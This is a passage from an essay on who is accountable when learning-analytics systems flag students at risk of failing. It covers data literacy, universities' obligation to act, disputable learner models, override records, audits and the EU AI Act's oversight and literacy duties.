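These answers would still be good even if Leah then missed the assignment, because the tutor acted sensibly on what they knew. A tutor who phones every flagged student without knowing what a flag means may help more students but could not give the first two answers. Those answers also depend on information that only the university or the developer can supply, and much of the disagreement about accountability is over who should supply it.

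### The case for data literacy

Tsai and Martinez-Maldonado, in *Human-Centered Approaches to Data-Informed Feedback*, argue that users need "data-informed feedback literacy", which extends the feedback literacy that Bennett and Folley applied to dashboards. Its critical side is understanding where the data came from and what learning analytics cannot show, and its productive side is using the feedback to change a belief or take action. Leah would need the critical side to see that her gap in activity reflects a field trip, and the productive side to decide whether to start her next assignment earlier anyway.

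They expect developers to share this work with users. In their account, teachers are best placed to judge whether a pattern in the data fits the purpose of the course. Students can say whether the data represent their work accurately and can fill in what is missing. Developers work with both groups from the start, and all three decide together how much inaccuracy is tolerable.

However, literacy does not give users facts that nobody has disclosed. Tsai and Martinez-Maldonado list four reasons why learning analytics is often used ineffectively: feedback without guidance on what to do, weak grounding in research on learning, users' limited skills, and distrust of data. Training users would mainly address their limited skills. There is also no proof that people who know more about AI rely on it more sensibly.

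The best reply is that the user has some necessary knowledge that no one else has. Even a perfectly documented model would have no data showing that Leah had read two chapters on a bus. A university that asked nothing of students would also have to interpret their data for them, and the students would get little practice managing their own study.

### The obligation to act

In *Ethics and Learning Analytics*, Prinsloo and Slade describe how their thinking developed as concern grew about surveillance and the unintended consequences of algorithms. In a 2017 conference paper, they named part of this thinking the "obligation to act", meaning that a university has a duty to respond if it learns from student data that some students are likely to fail. On this view, the institution also owes its staff and students systems they can understand, since it chooses the software and can refuse to buy a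 product that the vendor will not explain.

Meeting this obligation can take more staff than a university has. In the earlier example, a model flagged 160 of 1,000 students, and 70 of those 160 were going to fail. If the university has enough staff to phone only 80 flagged students and picks them at random, it will reach about 35 of the 70. It will have been warned about the other 35 and done nothing, whereas without the model it could at least have said that it did not know they were at risk.

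An obligation to act could therefore give universities a reason to stop looking for students at risk of failing. It could also lead to unwanted help, because 90 of the flagged students would pass anyway, and an adult student may prefer to be left alone.

Neither objection seems decisive. Switching the model off would not help any of the 100 students who are going to fail, and the university would still hold the records that could have identified most of them. A duty to act can be a duty to offer help that students are free to refuse. When resources are short, the university has to decide who gets them, a decision Prinsloo and Slade discuss as "educational triage". It could decide before the term starts who gets the 80 calls and what the other flagged students get instead, such as an email offering an appointment. It would then have a policy to defend, and individual tutors would not have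 to answer for a shortage they did not cause.

### Does user responsibility shift the burden?

Tsai, Perrotta and Gašević (2020) argue in *Empowering learners with personalised learning approaches?* that talk of empowering users can leave them with duties they have little power to carry out. Their argument draws on focus groups with 26 students and 18 teaching staff at a UK university.

Much of the evidence from Tsai and colleagues concerns consent. Students knew that the university collected data about them, but not who could see it or how it was used. One said that "you have to agree to share this data otherwise you wouldn't enrol". Reading a long policy would have taken time and was unlikely to change their decision, so it was reasonable not to read it. Yet by agreeing, they had formally accepted the consequences. Tsai and colleagues conclude that poor communication puts the burden of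 understanding those consequences on students. They also argue that opaque algorithms make it almost impossible for students to challenge how accurately analytics describe their learning.

The same reasoning can apply to action as well as consent. Suppose a student follows a recommendation to skip a topic and then fails a question on it. The university could truthfully say that it was only a recommendation, but the student could not have known that the system had based it on two lucky guesses. Some of the Canadian software students, who felt pushed to rely on AI they doubted, were in a similar position.

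If taken too far, this argument would excuse even a tutor who dismisses every flag without reading it, since that tutor has no power over the model either. But people with no control over a model still have some control over how they respond to it. A tutor can't change how the system calculates Leah's risk, but can look at the flag and ask her about it. It is therefore fair to ask the tutor why they rejected the flag, and to ask the university what the flag measures and how often it is wrong.

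Understood this way, a concern about burdens is compatible with teaching data literacy, and Yi-Shan Tsai has made both arguments. They conflict only when an institution offers a training course instead of information or support.

### Whom do students and teachers hold responsible?

In the focus groups, students and staff broadly agreed that students are responsible for their own learning. "We're adults," one student said, but added that guidance and pastoral care were still important, especially in the first few years. Another said that freedom sometimes "just makes you lost" and wanted instructors to show students the best route to a career.

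Staff worried more about doing too much. One thought that sending underperforming students to remedial classes took agency away from them. Another suggested that part of education was "being given the freedom to fail on your own". Staff also thought their workloads made the personal support students wanted unrealistic. If a university took on an obligation to act, the staff who had to carry it out could therefore resist, both on principle and for lack of time.

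These views are about responsibility for learning. They don't show whom students or staff would hold accountable for a false flag or a bad recommendation. The participants were volunteers from one university at an early stage of adopting learning analytics, and many had little or no experience of it.

An experiment could address the question more directly. Researchers could describe the same false flag to students and tutors, varying whether the university had disclosed the error rate and whether the tutor was allowed to override the system, and then ask who should have to explain what happened. If participants blamed the tutor equally in every version, they would be overlooking how much the tutor could have known or done.

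It also matters who makes the decisions. Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec (2026), in *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?*, argue that research often obscures this by treating agency as a proxy for engagement and self-regulation. A student who clicks on every recommendation looks highly engaged in a log, even if the system chose every step.

### Models that a student can dispute

An open learner model can let students dispute the system's assessment of them. Susan Bull and Helen Pain built an early example in the 1990s, a tutoring system called Mr Collins that taught where to place pronouns in European Portuguese. It displayed its confidence rating for a student's knowledge of a rule alongside the student's own rating. A student who disagreed could ask why, argue the point or take a short test to support their case.

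In the 2000s, Alice Kerly and Susan Bull let schoolchildren discuss such a model with a chatbot. The children's assessments of their own knowledge moved closer to the system's, and discussing the model brought them closer than just seeing it. This is encouraging, but closer agreement means more accurate self-assessment only if the model is right. A child who was right to disagree but gave in would also be counted as having improved.

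Zhao and colleagues recently proposed a related but untested group display that compares members' ratings of their own knowledge with an AI's assessment.

A learner can dispute an estimate of her skill, but how much that achieves depends on the weights in the formula behind it, which she can't easily dispute. Suppose the earlier learner, with four right answers, two wrong ones and a 71% estimate, thinks 90% would be fairer and asks for a test. With the same invented weights, one more right answer raises the estimate to only 77%, and she would need five in a row to pass 90%. If she instead thinks 71% is too high and gets the next question wrong, the estimate still rises, to 73%, because the formula gives some credit for practice even when the answer is wrong.

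Risk flags are harder to dispute than skill estimates because no short test can show whether a student will pass the course. But students can challenge the facts behind a flag. Some students in Bennett and Folley's study wanted to correct their attendance records, and a button for reporting errors would have given them a way to ask for corrections.

### Recording why people override an output

Tutors and teachers who can override an output can also record why. Suppose tutors dismiss 40 of the 160 flags. In 20 cases, they write that the student had told them about a planned absence, and two of these students later fail. In the other 20, they write that the student "seems engaged", and nine fail. That 45% failure rate is almost the same as the 44% rate among all flagged students. Knowing about absences helps these tutors identify false flags, but their impressions of engagement do not.

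Such records take time, and teachers may not keep them. Only three of the instructors in AlZoubi and Baran's study completed the reflection questions on their dashboard. A short menu of reasons with space for a comment would probably work better than an essay question.

Asking for reasons only when someone rejects an output would also be a mistake, because a busy tutor could avoid explaining anything by always agreeing with the system. Asking people to explain a random sample of all decisions would reduce the pressure to agree and show whether those who follow an output understand it.

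### Audits

An audit checks what a developer or institution claims about a system against evidence of how the system behaves. Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck, in *Audits for Trust*, propose a framework for judging whether an AI-based learning analytics system can be audited at all. It requires:

- Claims that someone can verify, about whether the system is valid, useful and ethical.
- Evidence about the data, the model and the wider system, in the form of documentation, logs, or raw sources such as code.
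- A way for auditors to test the claims with that evidence, such as monitoring tools or direct technical access.

They applied this to the dropout predictor in version 4.3 of Moodle, a learning management system, and found that incomplete documentation, insufficient monitoring and a lack of test data limited how well anyone could audit it. The model comes untrained and learns from the records of the institution that installs it. The same software could therefore make different errors at two universities, so a university has to measure the errors itself rather than rely on another university's results or the developer's assurances.

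Measuring a model's errors is difficult once staff act on its predictions. Suppose tutors phone the 160 flagged students and help ten pass who would otherwise have failed. Only 60 of the flagged students now fail, so an auditor who compares flags with results will count 100 false flags instead of 90, and the model will look worse the more students the tutors help to pass. The auditor needs to know whom the tutors contacted and, ideally, the results of some flagged students whom nobody contacted. A university with an obligation to act may be unwilling to leave any flagged students uncontacted.

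Fernsel and colleagues also note that test data representing marginalised students are especially scarce, and that audits must be repeated because models can change after installation. Once a university has retrained a model, an audit from the year of purchase provides little evidence about it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these expectations into law. It places duties on providers, which develop systems, and on deployers, which use them, such as a university that gives its tutors a risk dashboard.

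The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems for admitting students, evaluating learning outcomes, deciding what level of education someone can access, and detecting cheating in tests. The classification depends on the intended use, as examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* show. A learning assistant that reports students' strengths and weaknesses is high-risk if teachers also use the reports to decide grades, but a pronunciation tool that gives feedback only to help students improve is not.

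How the law treats a dropout flag that a tutor uses only to offer help is less clear. Fernsel and colleagues think AI-based learning analytics can count as high-risk because it affects educational success. But the Commission's examples exclude from the high-risk category a learning companion for neurodivergent students that informs teaching and does not determine grades, which suggests that some support tools are not high-risk. A university cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by having a tutor make the final decision, because under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not affect a system's classification.

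The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of the high-risk rules. The table gives the current dates.

| Provision | Main requirement | When it applies to education |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of their staff | Since 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Providers design high-risk systems that people can understand and override | From 2 December 2027 |
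| Deployers' duties (Article 26) | Deployers assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and keep logs | From 2 December 2027 |
| Right to explanation (Article 86) | Deployers explain certain decisions based on high-risk systems | Unclear |

If a high-risk system is in use before 2 December 2027, the rules generally apply to it only after a significant change to its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A private college could therefore use an unchanged system without following these rules for longer than a public authority could.

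**Human oversight.** The oversight rule in the European Commission's *Article 14* comes close to the questions in the table about Leah's flag. A provider must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and disregard or reverse the output. This can help them explain their decisions well, but the article does not require them to record why they accepted or rejected an output, so it does not ensure that anyone has to give an explanation.

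The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so a university could not leave oversight of a dashboard to an untrained tutor. The university must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists in decisions about them, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use presents certain serious risks.

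Deployers must keep the system's logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for no less than six months. In education, six months may be too short. If a university deleted the log of an October flag in April, a student who failed in June could not use it to find out what the system had predicted. Article 26 does not require the university to help a student whom the system flags, so the Act does not create an obligation to act in Prinsloo and Slade's sense.

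The AI literacy duty covers all AI systems, including low-risk ones. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff and others who use AI on their behalf, but they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Before it was amended, the duty required them to ensure literacy. According to the amendment's preamble, such a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden on smaller ones.

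The duty seems to cover a tutor who reads flags for the university, but probably not a student who reads a dashboard about herself. The duty doesn't require evidence that the training works. A short text like the one in the Estonian puzzle study might count as a measure, even though that text had no clear benefit.

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A student rejected by a university because of an automated admissions system could probably use it. A student who was flagged but never got a phone call might struggle to show that the university had made any decision about her.

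It is unclear whether students can use this right yet. The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, and according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendment kept that date except where it set specific ones. The amendment set no specific date for Article 86. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify education systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. AlgoSoc expects the right to have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

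Before selling a high-risk education system, a provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, but can do this without an outside assessor. Public institutions that deploy high-risk systems must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* sets out. These checks could give a tutor some of the information needed to explain Leah's flag, but only if the university passes it on.
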